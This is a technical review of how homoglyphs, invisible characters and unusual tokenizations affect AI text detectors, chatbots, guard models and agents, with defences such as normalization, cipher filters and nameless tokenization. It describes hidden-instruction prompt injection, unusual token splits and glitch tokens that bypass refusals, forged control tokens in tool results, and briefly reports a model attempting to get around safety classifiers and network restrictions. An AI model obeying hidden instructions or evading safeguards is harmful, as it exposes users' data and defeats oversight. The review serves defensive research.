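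*GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition that tested 23 detectors from nine teams, along with several existing ones, on 11 kinds of altered text. Each detector's threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human texts. Homoglyphs were the hardest alteration, with detectors catching an average of 49.2% of machine text, compared with 64.3% over all the conditions. Paraphrasing was the next hardest, at 60.6%.

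The average hides large differences between detectors:

| Detector | Unaltered text | Homoglyphs | Zero-width spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leidos v1.0.2 | 99.3% | 97.3% | 92.7% |
| Pangram | 99.3% | 91.9% | 99.3% |
| MOSAIC-5 | 74.5% | 90.2% | 85.5% |
| Binoculars | 79.0% | 37.7% | 99.1% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa-large | 55.7% | 21.3% | 99.9% |

Homoglyphs don't always defeat a detector. The two winning teams, Leidos and Pangram, lost little performance to them, and Pangram ran all its input through text normalization first. The organizers had also given the teams the code that produced the alterations, an advantage that detectors in ordinary use lack.

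Some detectors did better on altered text than on the original. For example, OpenAI's old detector caught about half of the machine texts when they were unaltered and nearly all of them when they contained zero-width spaces. Strange characters can evidently raise or lower a detector's score. Because the organizers altered only the machine-written documents, a detector trained on their data could also learn to treat odd characters as a sign of machine writing. That would raise its score in the competition, but in practice it might label a person's writing as machine-written because they had pasted in a passage containing such characters.

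In all these tests the altered text goes to a classifier, which returns a score. A chat model can instead write a fluent answer to a different question from the one asked. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) altered homework questions so that students could still read them but chatbots would get them wrong. One question asks the student to prove or disprove a statement about the product of 7x and y, where the 7 is a lookalike character. ChatGPT left out the 7 and proved the textbook version of the statement, about xy. In another question, a puzzle about measuring water, the size of the largest jug was changed from 8 to a lookalike of 6. Gemini solved the well-known version with an 8-gallon jug.

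Heavier changes often did less harm. Both chatbots answered a familiar question correctly after the researchers altered nearly all its characters, even though people found it hard to read. The chatbots probably identified the question from what remained and filled in the rest from memorized text. This also explains the wrong answers, because the memorized version of the jug puzzle has an 8 in it. When the researchers deleted the word "rational" from a well-known problem, without adding any lookalikes, the chatbots put it back.

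The lookalikes are thus only part of the cause. Alexander and colleagues fooled ChatGPT and Gemini on all 69 of their text-only questions, but they picked characters that the chatbots had already failed to recognize, and they retried each question until the chatbot got it wrong. This took an average of 1.54 attempts for ChatGPT and 1.67 for Gemini. The lowest reported number of altered characters is zero, so in at least one case the chatbot apparently failed on a reworded question with no lookalikes. They don't report asking the same questions with an ordinary 7 or 6, which would have shown how many of the errors came from memory alone.

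### When a model reads text that people cannot see

A long enough run of invisible characters can represent a whole sentence, which a model may be able to read even though nothing appears on the screen. An email or web page could therefore hide instructions to an AI assistant from the assistant's user. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated such an attack on Microsoft Copilot, in which invisible text led the assistant to leak private data through hidden links.

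Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, measured how often models follow such instructions. He took 30 trivia questions and hid in each one an instruction to reply with a different, wrong answer. The experiment used two families of invisible characters, zero-width characters and a block called Unicode Tags. Some prompts gave no hint that anything was hidden, while others named the characters or explained in full how to decode them. Half of the conditions also gave the model a tool for running Python code. A reply counted as compliance only if it contained the hidden answer and not the visible question's right answer. Graves graded 8,308 replies from five models, and these are the rates over all the prompts with hidden text:

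| Model | Without the code tool | With the code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

(A ranking later in the paper gives lower rates for the code tool, such as 25.0% for Haiku. That is exactly the average of 0.8% and 49.2%, and the other models' figures are also close to their averages, so the ranking seems to combine both conditions under the wrong label.)

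As with counting letters, the tool lets a model write a short program that handles the characters exactly, instead of working out each one from tokens it has rarely seen.

The rates in both columns depend heavily on the hints. When the prompt contained none, compliance was at most 1.1% without the tool and between 0% and 11% with it. An attacker who controls only a web page can't normally add decoding instructions to the system prompt, the developer's instructions that come before a conversation. The high rates therefore mainly show what the models can decode when someone explains how, which is also Graves's interpretation. They matter more for systems where an outsider can influence the prompt, such as an assistant that loads descriptions of its tools from other companies.

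The five models also differed in which invisible characters they responded to. With the tool and hints, GPT-5.2 followed 69–70% of the instructions hidden in zero-width characters but almost none of those in Unicode Tags, while Claude Opus 4 followed all the Tags instructions and only 48–68% of the zero-width ones. Graves suggests that the companies' tokenizers represent the characters differently, but he didn't inspect the vocabularies. Claude Haiku complied slightly more often with zero-width characters, which doesn't fit his summary that Anthropic's models prefer Tags.

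### Filters and warnings in current products

Another explanation is that OpenAI removes Tags characters before the model receives them. Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026) provide evidence for this in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*. They built a tool that lets teachers use characters from the Tags block to hide an instruction in a homework assignment. If a student pastes the assignment into a chatbot and it follows the instruction, its response will include a reminder about doing one's own work and a fixed code word that the teacher can search for.

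In tests up to July 2026, Claude, Gemini, Grok and the older GPT-4 models added the code word in every trial, but the GPT-5 models never did. Aiersilan and colleagues attribute the GPT-5 result to filtering, citing independent audits that found ChatGPT now strips these characters. Google has said it doesn't consider the issue a security problem and has no plans to remove the characters for Gemini.

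A filter limited to the Tags block would also explain why GPT-5.2 could still decode zero-width characters in Graves's test. Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* that ChatGPT's public interface did not filter out the invisible characters they used, which fits this explanation too. The tokenizer explanation is less convincing, since a byte-level vocabulary such as OpenAI's can encode every character. But the question remains open, because Graves used the API and the other two studies used ChatGPT, which may process input differently.

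Aiersilan and colleagues similarly claim that the Tags characters "do not survive tokenization" in Llama 3. Llama 3's vocabulary is based on GPT-4's, which has a token for every byte, so the characters should reach the model in some form. It seems more likely that a filter removed them before tokenization or that the model couldn't interpret the resulting bytes.

The two studies appear to contradict each other about Claude. Without hints or tools, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 almost never followed Graves's hidden instructions, while Aiersilan and colleagues rate the Claude 4 models as following theirs every time. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. Graves's instruction conflicted with the visible question, and a reply that gave both answers didn't count as following it. The teachers' instruction only asked for an addition, so the model could obey it and still do the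 homework. Aiersilan and colleagues also tested closed models through their chat websites and based their ratings partly on other people's reports. A model with a low rate in Graves's test may therefore still follow invisible text in other settings.

Products also change quickly. In August 2026, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash still followed the hidden instruction in all six trials each, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no sign of it. Claude Opus 5 did something new by telling the user that the message contained hidden characters with instructions, summarizing them, and saying that it had not acted on them.

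Aiersilan and colleagues then tested whether a visible request could override the invisible one. Asking for no extra lines or code words failed in five of six trials with Grok 4.5 and in all six with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but always worked with Gemini 3.6 Flash. Asking the model to ignore any instructions inside the pasted text worked in nearly every trial with all three models. Having the model restate the assignment and pasting the restatement into a new chat also worked in nearly every trial, because the restatement contained no hidden characters.

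Some people also use invisible text openly. The organizers of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, announced beforehand that they would hide marks in the material for reviewers, to catch those who had a chatbot write their reviews. Li, Eichler and colleagues use invisible characters to detect whether someone has fine-tuned a model on a writer's documents without permission. They put the two halves of an invisible mark in different parts of each document. If a model given the first half writes the second, it has probably trained on the documents. With at most 60 marked documents among 1,000, the method detected 96.7% of the marks in use, and it never detected marks that the researchers had kept out of training.

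This works only because a model learns invisible characters from its training data the same way it learns visible ones. The marks survived six standard programs for cleaning training data and ten common tokenizers, so developers can't assume that ordinary data cleaning has removed invisible text.

### What normalization fixes and what it costs

Normalization replaces equivalent or lookalike characters with one standard form before the tokenizer runs. NFKC, one of several versions Unicode defines, turns bold, circled and other styled letters into plain ones, so a styled word produces the same tokens as the ordinary word.

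NFKC normalization, which converts many styled characters to plain ones, can greatly reduce the accuracy a model loses to them. Altıntaş and colleagues gave questions in styled characters to 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers. On average the models lost 53% of their usual accuracy, but the one using the tokenizer of XGLM, a multilingual model, lost only 11%. That tokenizer applies NFKC. Each of the other 13 models lost more than half, including the byte-level one, which lost 53%. Reading bytes avoids rare subword tokens, but a styled letter has different bytes from a plain one, so the model still has to learn that they mean the same thing.

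The drawback is that XGLM's tokenizer can't represent styled text. A model that uses it can't tell whether a user typed a plain or a circled letter, and can't write a circled one if asked. NFKC also removes distinctions that matter. For example, it turns 10² into 102.

NFKC doesn't convert lookalikes from other alphabets to Latin letters, because characters such as the Cyrillic "а" are letters in their own right. In Creanga and Dinu's detector test, 41% of the altered texts escaped detection both before and after NFKC was applied. The share fell to 2% when the researchers added a table that replaced common lookalikes with their Latin counterparts.

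The tests covered only English, where a table that replaces lookalikes with Latin letters does little harm. In Russian text, the table would replace some letters of a word and leave the others, creating the mix of alphabets it is meant to remove. A more careful filter could change only words that mix alphabets, but it would miss a word made up entirely of lookalikes.

Removing invisible characters can also damage legitimate text. As Graves points out, Indic scripts need zero-width joiners to display some letter combinations properly, and many emoji consist of simpler emoji linked by the same character. Without it, the emoji for a woman astronaut splits into a woman and a rocket. Persian uses a related character inside many ordinary words. The emoji for the flags of England, Scotland and Wales contain characters from the Tags block, so stripping the whole block turns all three into a plain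 black flag. Graves therefore recommends filters that look for the particular patterns in hidden messages.

Boucher and colleagues tried a more general defence that turns the text into an image and reads it back with optical character recognition, so that the model receives only what a person would see. This stopped all attacks that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most that used homoglyphs. It also lowered the quality of ordinary translations by 6.2%, because the recognition software sometimes misread unaltered text.

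The drawbacks of normalization matter less for a classifier than for a chat model. A classifier only has to return a score, so a developer can aggressively normalize the copy it reads and leave the original alone. The same applies to guard models, which screen text for harmful content. A chat model may have to reproduce its input or explain why that input doesn't work. If a program fails because one variable name contains a Cyrillic "а", a model that receives the normalized version can't find the error.

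## Why can safety measures fail when only the tokens change?

Safety measures can fail even when a text's characters are ordinary and only its tokens are unusual. Normalization does nothing in this case because it only rewrites characters. A model's safety training may not cover the tokens it receives, a guard model may split a text differently from the model it protects, and a tokenizer may turn a user's text into control tokens. Glitch tokens may also weaken refusals, though how much is less clear.

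### Refusals learned on one split

Developers usually teach a model to refuse after pretraining, by training it further on a much smaller set of requests and suitable responses. The tokenizer gives every request *x* in that set its canonical tokenization, T(x). For harmful requests, training therefore raises

P(refusal | T(x))

and does nothing directly to P(refusal | v) for any other token sequence *v* that spells the same text. Whether the model refuses those depends on how far the training generalizes.

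In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) found that models give substantive answers to harmful requests they usually refuse when the text is split into tokens in some unusual ways. They suggest that pretraining covers enough text for models to understand many splits of a word, but safety training is too small to teach refusal across as many. A model can therefore understand a request in a form it hasn't learned to refuse. Zheng and colleagues' finding that instruction-tuned models keep most of their performance on random splits fits the first part of this explanation. The explanation is still a hypothesis, which could be tested directly by varying the amount of safety training and checking whether refusal spreads to more splits.

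The simplest defence is for the service to turn the tokens it receives back into text and run its own tokenizer on the result. The model then receives the same tokens whether a customer sends lo, w, est or low, est for "lowest". A service that accepts only text already runs its own tokenizer on all input.

Geh and colleagues argue that re-encoding fully solves the problem only if no two tokens decode to the same text, but most deployed tokenizers have such duplicates. For example, Gemma 2 has two tokens for the letter q. The researchers count 8,381 such pairs in its vocabulary, 121,995 in OLMo 2's and 309,862 in Llama 3's. But duplicates shouldn't let an unusual split through, because the tokenizer always encodes a given text the same way. The more likely risk is that decoding loses information. Many of the pairs are probably character fragments, which software turns into the same replacement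 symbol when it decodes them one at a time. 787 such fragments would make 787 × 786 / 2 = 309,291 pairs, nearly all of Llama 3's total. A service can avoid this loss by joining the bytes of all the tokens before decoding them.

Re-encoding has other limits. Some customers need to send tokens directly, for instance for fine-tuning, and a text-only service doesn't let them. Re-encoding also can't protect a model with public weights, because whoever runs the model controls the tokenizer.

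For services that accept only text, however, researchers can overestimate the danger. Many attacks search over token IDs and find some sequences that no text can produce, because the tokenizer would merge characters across the boundary between the attacker's text and its surroundings. Earlier software checked for this by decoding and re-encoding the attacker's text alone, which misses these merges. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for robustness research, includes checks that account for them.

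An older defence has the confusingly similar name "re-tokenization" but deliberately produces non-canonical splits. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) describes a version in which the tokenizer skips 20% of its merges at random. This may break up an attack that depends on exact tokens. But if Geh and colleagues are right, it also splits harmful requests differently from how they were split when the model learned to refuse them.

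Developers can also train a model on many splits of the same text. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on multiple-choice questions about the letters in words. After ordinary fine-tuning, it answered 94% correctly on canonical input but only 6.1% when a program searched for the most damaging splits. When fine-tuned on randomly drawn splits instead, it answered 69.6% correctly under the same kind of search. Accuracy on canonical input hardly changed, and running the model took no more compute.

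Models trained on a uniform sample of all possible splits withstood the search better than models trained with an existing method that repeatedly cuts a token into two smaller tokens. That method can't produce every split. For example, it can't split "revolution" into re + vol + ution if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary.

Geh and colleagues suspect that a full solution requires building safety into pretraining. Steger and colleagues' result suggests that fine-tuning alone can help a good deal, but they measured answers about letters, not refusals. An equally large improvement in refusals would still let many harmful requests through when someone searches for the right split.

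### When the guard reads something else

A guard model has its own tokenizer and training data, so it may misread a text that the chat model understands. Suppose a guard's vocabulary had no token for "low". It would receive "lowest" as l, o, w, est, while the chat model received low, est. Each split would be canonical for its own tokenizer, so re-encoding the text would change neither. Zhan, Song and colleagues note in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) that attackers can exploit the way a guard segments text.

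A partial defence is to have the guard check the model's reply as well as the request. Instruction-tuned models tend to answer in normal English even when the input looks odd, so the guard may detect a harmful reply after missing the request. This doesn't help if the reply is also in a form that the guard can't parse.

Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, propose a filter for requests in ciphers and similar encodings, which a chat model can often decode and a guard often can't. A BPE tokenizer has long tokens only for strings that were common in its training sample, so it breaks enciphered text into short ones. The filter calculates

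characters per token = number of characters in the text / number of tokens

and flags any text that falls below a threshold. For example, a 613-character English passage takes 128 tokens in GPT-4o's tokenizer, or 4.79 characters per token. With every letter shifted three places along the alphabet, it takes 294 tokens, or 2.09 characters per token. The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92, so the filter flags only the enciphered version.

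Zychlinski and Kainan tested the filter on nearly 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each, using four tokenizers. Its accuracy was between 99.7% and 99.9%. The filter adds almost no computation, because the service has to tokenize the text anyway. Filters based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, require running a model and separated plain prompts from encoded ones less clearly.

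The filter also appears to flag some ordinary prompts. With each tokenizer, its accuracy was exactly the same on four of the five encodings, which suggests that it caught all the encoded prompts in those four and that its errors were the same ordinary prompts each time. If so, it wrongly flagged about 0.4% of ordinary prompts with Llama 3.2's tokenizer and 1.2% with Gemma 3's. At those rates, a service that receives a million ordinary English prompts a day would block 4,000 to 12,000 of them. The rate could be higher on new text, since Zychlinski and Kainan appear to have chosen the thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy.

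The filter works much less well in other languages. Chinese and Arabic text, like enciphered text, has few characters per token, so a threshold set for English can't reliably distinguish it from a cipher. Zychlinski and Kainan add a second check with GPT-2's tokenizer, which often splits one Chinese character across several tokens. Each token counts as at least one character when decoded separately, so a three-character Chinese greeting that takes six tokens decodes to at least twice its original length. Ordinary English decodes to its original length, so a ratio of decoded to original length above 1 identifies text in another script. The researchers did not test enciphered Chinese or Arabic, so the filter's value for those languages is unknown.

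They also report no separate test on source code. Code is full of brackets, short names and numbers, which are often split into short tokens, so it could easily cause false alarms. A developer would need to measure how often this happens before using the filter on a coding assistant.

The filter can also miss an encoded passage inside a long ordinary message, because the message's average stays above the threshold. Zychlinski and Kainan address this by applying the filter to a sliding window of, for example, five tokens. But a 500-token message has 496 of these windows, and an unusual name or a product code in any of them could set off a false alarm.

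The filter detects unusual text rather than harmful requests, so it also blocks harmless encoded text. It can also miss unusual splits of ordinary text. Llama 3 normally splits "penguin" into p + enguin, but peng + uin is also possible. Both splits have two tokens, or 3.5 characters per token, so the filter can't distinguish them by that ratio.

### When a user's text becomes a control token

Every control token has a written form and a number. By default, the tokenizer converts the written form to the number wherever it occurs, including inside a user's message or a web page. The written forms are public for models with public weights. Someone who controls part of the input can therefore imitate the start of a new message, using the same token numbers as the chat software.

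*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) audited 256 widely used chat tokenizers and found that all of them convert such text into control tokens. The usual fix is an option in Hugging Face's software that encodes these strings as ordinary subwords, but control tokens could still be forged in 56.6% of the tokenizers with it on. The option covers only tokens that the model's developer has labelled "special", and many developers don't give that label to the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning. Forgery still worked on 84.7% of Qwen's tokenizers and 72.2% of DeepSeek's, but on none of the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

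Zhan and colleagues found the same weakness in 33 of 67 distinct tokenizer configurations, which cover 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models. The unprotected markers matter most for AI agents, which read web pages, emails and other outside text as tool results.

To measure how much the control tokens themselves contribute, Zhan and colleagues gave simulated agents tool results containing an instruction from an attacker, framed as a new message. The text was always the same, but the markers reached the model either as control tokens or as ordinary subwords. Subwords take up more tokens, so a third version kept the control tokens and split ordinary words elsewhere until the lengths matched. The researchers then calculated

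Δ = success rate with control tokens, at matched length − success rate with subwords

where success means that the agent called the attacker's chosen tool. For Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, Δ was between 39 and 66 percentage points. Llama's rate, for example, fell from 97.8% to 39.7% in one of the two sets of cases. For Qwen3-8B, Δ was only 8.1 points in one set and 0.5 in the other.

The researchers attribute this to post-training, where control tokens occur only at genuine message boundaries, so the model learns to treat the tokens' embeddings as a sign that new instructions follow. With subwords, it has to infer the boundary from the wording. Qwen3-8B seems to do this in its written reasoning. When the researchers suppressed that reasoning, Δ rose from 8.1 to 49.8 points.

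### Nameless tokenization

Yang and colleagues' defence gives control tokens no written form that a user could type. The tokens keep their numbers and embeddings, and the model doesn't change. If C is the set of control tokens and E(t) is the set of tokens that the encoder produces from a text *t*, the aim is that

E(t) ∩ C = ∅

for every text an attacker could write. In other words, no text ever produces a control token.

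A tokenizer normally checks text against a separate table of control tokens before it applies any merge rules. Yang and colleagues copy the tokenizer and empty this table in the copy. They fill in the chat template with placeholders for the messages, find the control tokens that the template added, and insert their token IDs directly. The copied tokenizer encodes everything else, including the messages. Text in a message that looks like a control token therefore reaches the model with its characters intact, but encoded as ordinary subwords.

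Emptying the table is enough only if the control tokens aren't also in the main vocabulary. Zhan and colleagues, who built a similar encoder, found five tool markers in the main vocabulary of Kimi-K2. For such cases, their encoder picks the shortest split of the text that contains no control token. Such a split always exists because the vocabulary includes every byte. They also warn against calling the BPE component directly as a shortcut. That shortcut works on the strings a developer would probably test, but it drops leading spaces and some accents, and returns nothing for emoji.

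Nameless tokenization barely affects ordinary use. It produced the same tokens as the standard method on every prompt without an attack, and average accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 89.1%. It also helps models handle legitimate text that contains control-token markers, such as a chat log that a developer wants to debug. On questions that required a model to copy, identify, count or redact these markers, accuracy rose from 8.5% to 59.9%. With filters that delete or alter the markers, accuracy was at most 24.1%.

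Its effect on attacks is much more mixed. Yang and colleagues inserted the same instruction into the input of five models, with different text around it. The table shows how often the models followed the instruction when their system prompt described only the task:

| What the inserted text imitates | Standard tokenization | Nameless tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| A new user message | 99.9% | 92.8% |
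| A system message | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| A tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |

Making forged text look like a new user message raised the success rate by 30.4 points, and using the real control tokens raised it by another 7.1. The control tokens mattered more for forged tool results, but that average covers only two models, and nearly all the increase came from Qwen3.8-27B.

Forged system messages became more effective on average under nameless tokenization, apparently because the imitation now stays inside the user's message as text. Their success rate rose from 25.7% to 90.9% for Llama-3.1-8B but fell from 100% to 71.3% for Qwen3.8-27B. A deployer therefore can't assume that nameless tokenization makes every attack less likely to succeed.

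The defence does better when the system prompt also tells the model to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it. These are the success rates for forged user messages with that warning:

| Model | Standard tokenization | Markers deleted | Nameless tokenization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.1% | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.3% | 45.3% | 50.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 99.0% | 0.7% | 23.3% |
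| Qwen3.8-27B | 45.9% | 66.6% | 41.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.3% | 99.0% | 100.0% |

Deleting the markers gave more protection than nameless tokenization on three of the five models, but it also damaged legitimate text. Neither method helped GPT-OSS-20B, which followed the instruction almost every time. Yang and colleagues don't report results for forged system messages with the warning in place, so it is unclear whether the increase in the first table persists.

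These results also help reconcile the two studies. For Llama-3.1-8B, Zhan and colleagues found that control tokens made a difference of 50 to 58 points, while Yang and colleagues found a difference of only 0.3 points without the warning but 48.3 with it. Without the warning, Llama almost always followed the forged message in either form, so the control tokens could make almost no difference.

Another approach is to train models to keep instructions and data apart. One such model, ASIDE, followed almost none of the inserted instructions under either kind of tokenization, but it was 11.4 points less accurate on ordinary tasks than a comparable model without the method. With a different method, ISE, nameless tokenization reduced the success rate of forged user messages from 26.0% to 2.0% but raised the rate for forged system messages from 20.6% to 63.2%. Developers should test such defences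 together, since one can undo part of another's benefit.

Attackers can also adapt by searching for substitute markers. When Zhan and colleagues encoded every marker as subwords, an attacker who did this came within 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points of the original success rate. Nameless tokenization prevents text from becoming a control token, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore text that resembles one or has a similar effect.

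### Do glitch tokens weaken refusals?

Two papers report that repairing glitch tokens makes models much safer, but their figures are very different. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that glitch tokens can bypass safety measures in many models, and that its repair, GlitchEdit, reduced the average rate of unsafe behaviour from 96.36% to 2.87%. The later *GlitchPatch* (Tang and colleagues) reports a rate of 23.4% before repair, 8.8% with GlitchEdit and 6.1% with its new repair. The papers have the same first three authors, so the second is not an independent replication.

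For each of three open models, *GlitchPatch* put a randomly chosen glitch token into each of 1,000 harmful requests. GPT-5.6-Terra judged the responses and agreed with two human annotators on 93 of 100 samples. Before the repair, it judged 30.9% of Mistral-7B's responses unsafe, 22.1% of Qwen3.8-27B's and 17.3% of Llama-3.1-70B's.

Tang and colleagues say that this test follows the earlier paper's protocol and reproduces its findings, yet the initial rates differ by a factor of four. Differences in the tokens and models used may partly explain the gap. *GlitchPatch* drew its tokens from its broad census, which includes many that a model can repeat but can't spell or count. The abstract of *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* gives neither its selection method nor the rates for individual models, so it isn't enough to explain the difference.

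Neither that abstract nor the *GlitchPatch* safety test gives a rate for the same requests without glitch tokens. The added risk from a glitch token is

unsafe rate with the token − unsafe rate without it

and both papers' initial figures supply only the first term. If the three models gave unsafe answers to 20% of the requests anyway, glitch tokens would add 3.4 points to reach 23.4%. If the normal rate were 2%, they would add 21.4.

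The repaired rate is a partial substitute for this baseline. GlitchPatch keeps the text the same and changes only the tokens, so the drop from 23.4% to 6.1% is good evidence that the tokens affected the responses. A control that split ordinary tokens in the same requests would make this evidence stronger. But splitting alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because Geh and colleagues found that unusual splits can weaken refusals. Glitch tokens therefore probably weaken refusals in these three models. How much they add to the normal rate of unsafe answers is unknown, and the 96.36% figure doesn't measure it.

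## Why do fluent answers and ordinary benchmarks hide these failures?

Many programs stop with an error message when they can't read their input, but a language model continues from whatever tokens it receives. A model that has misread a name therefore still writes a well-formed answer, but about something else. For example, the reply to "fortawesome" was a good description of a game.

### Fluency depends mostly on the surrounding text

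Tang and colleagues measured how much a glitch token disturbs a model's reading of the text around it. They had GPT-5.6-Terra write sentences of 40 to 60 tokens, each containing a glitch token, and a question for each sentence that depended only on the ordinary words nearby. Three models answered an average of 89.4% of these questions correctly. Replacing the glitch tokens with smaller pieces changed the average by only 0.1 percentage points, so the glitch tokens hardly affected how the models read the rest of the sentence.

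Another experiment used passages of about 200 tokens and measured how well ten models predicted the 32 tokens that followed a glitch token. The measure is

loss = −[log p(t_1) + log p(t_2) + … + log p(t_32)]

where p(t_i) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Repairing the glitch token reduced the loss by only 3.8% on average. Grammar, topic and the last few words make most of a passage predictable even when the model can't read one name in it. But this total can hide a serious error, because a passage may refer back to the name only once or twice. The sample also included tokens that the models can repeat but can't spell or count, so the effect of the worst tokens is probably larger.

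A confident tone also doesn't show that the model has read its input correctly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Nothing links those cases to tokenization, but a confident tone gives users no more warning when tokenization causes the error.

### What a benchmark average leaves out

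Tang and colleagues also ran the ten models on four standard benchmarks before and after their repair, which fixed about 85% of the glitch tokens. The benchmarks were MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science), GSM8K (math word problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The table compares the average benchmark score with the separate results for the practical tasks described earlier. Five of the models did those tasks, with a glitch token in every input.

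| Test | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four benchmarks | 70.82% | 70.83% |
| Questions about a named thing | 43.7% | 69.3% |
| Copying a sentence exactly | 39.5% | 65.7% |
| Completing code that uses the token as a name | 52.6% | 68.3% |

Before the repair, 70.7% of the sampled tokens caused a failure on at least one of the three practical tasks. The average on those tasks rose from 45.2% to 67.8% after the repair, but no model's average across the four benchmarks moved by more than 0.025 points, the effect of a single question when each benchmark has 1,000. Five models gained a question, two lost one and three stayed the same.

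Only 1.9% of the benchmark questions contain a glitch token, and the answer seldom depends on it. The repair changed the tokens of 489 questions, counted across all ten models, but only five answers became right and two became wrong. MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice and GSM8K asks for a number, so these tests rarely require a model to write out an unusual string. Glitch tokens were most common in HumanEval, where they appeared in 7.6% of tasks, but the repair changed none of the results there.

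Even if the benchmark questions had depended on their glitch tokens as heavily as the practical tasks did, the average would barely have shown it. HumanEval is small but counts for a quarter of the average, so the weighted share of questions with a glitch token is 3.1%. The repair would then have raised the average by about

3.1% × 22.6 points = 0.7 points

The choice of questions alone typically shifts an average of these four tests by about one point. A developer who saw only the unrepaired model's score would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

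A good benchmark score is therefore almost no evidence that a model can read its whole vocabulary. The 45.2% figure doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose tokens that the models had already failed on. They also didn't run the same tasks with normal tokens, so some of the errors may come from the tasks themselves. The gain of 22.6 points is a better measure of the damage than the gap between 45.2% and a perfect score.

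### Rare faults and small tests

Across the ten models, the repair corrected 5 of 31,640 benchmark answers, or about one in 6,300. Suppose that a fault affects one request in 10,000, which is a similar rate. If a test has *n* independent questions and the fault occurs at rate *p*, the chance that the test misses it completely is

(1 − p)^n

If a fault affects one in 10,000 inputs, a test of 1,000 questions has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of missing it. A service that handles a million requests a day would encounter it about 100 times a day. A developer would need about 30,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

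Even if a model shows no tokenization faults on 1,000 benchmark questions, its fault rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean 3,000 faults a day in that service. A single fault among the 1,000 answers would look like an ordinary mistake, since models get many benchmark questions wrong for other reasons.

The same mismatch of scale affects safety testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They propose a way to forecast failures too rare to appear in a small test. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model's response will show the unwanted behaviour, even if no response has shown it yet. The highest probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries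 grows, so they fit a line to the ten highest and extend it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten.

This method works for jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) because a prompt that fails once often has a small chance of succeeding, which shows up when the model answers it many times. The method works less well for glitch tokens, because a prompt without the token provides no evidence of the fault, however often the model answers it. If none of the 900 test queries contains the token, the ten highest probabilities contain no information about it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation set may be too small to capture the extreme cases.

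Monitoring a model in use can find behaviour this rare. Anthropic monitored internal responses from Claude Opus 5 and reports that fewer than 0.01% involved attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. Those attempts are visible in what the model writes or does, but a fluent answer about the wrong company looks normal unless it is checked against the company the user meant.

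### Averages over languages and questions

Averages can also hide a group of inputs on which a model does very badly. If 26 languages lose 5% of their usual score and a 27th loses 60%, the average loss is only 7%. The results on unusual splits show a milder version of this pattern, since models that cope well with them in English lose much more in some other languages.

Ghosh and Jyothi found differences within English as well. They used a statistical model to predict whether Llama, Qwen and Gemma models would answer a science question correctly when its text was split into tokens in an unusual way. Among questions with the same result under the usual split, one extra token per word in the usual split cut the odds of a right answer by about two-thirds (a factor of e^−1.11, or 0.33). English questions rarely differ by a whole token per word, so the typical effect is smaller. An overall English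 score doesn't show that the questions most at risk are those with names and technical terms that the tokenizer already breaks into pieces.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes plain failure from performance that looks adequate but is unstable. Ordinary benchmarks are designed to detect plain failure. They present each question in one wording with one tokenization, so they do not reveal when a missing space or a different split into tokens would have changed a correct answer.

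### Missing token records and unreliable explanations

Even when someone notices a strange answer, the records may not contain the tokens that caused it, because most software for calling a model sends and receives text rather than tokens. Suppose a model using the toy vocabulary writes "lowest" as the three tokens "lo", "w" and "est". The log stores only the word, and anyone who tokenizes it later gets two tokens, "low" and "est".

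vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes this problem in reinforcement learning, where a training program adjusts a model according to how well its own outputs did. If the program rebuilds the tokens from text, it may adjust the probabilities of tokens the model never produced. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, can now return the exact token numbers. LMSYS (2026) recommends a rule called Token-In-Token-Out for AI agents, under which the training program must use exactly the sequence that the model received and produced. This matters especially for agents because one task can involve a long chain of model calls and tool results, each with its own conversion to and from text.

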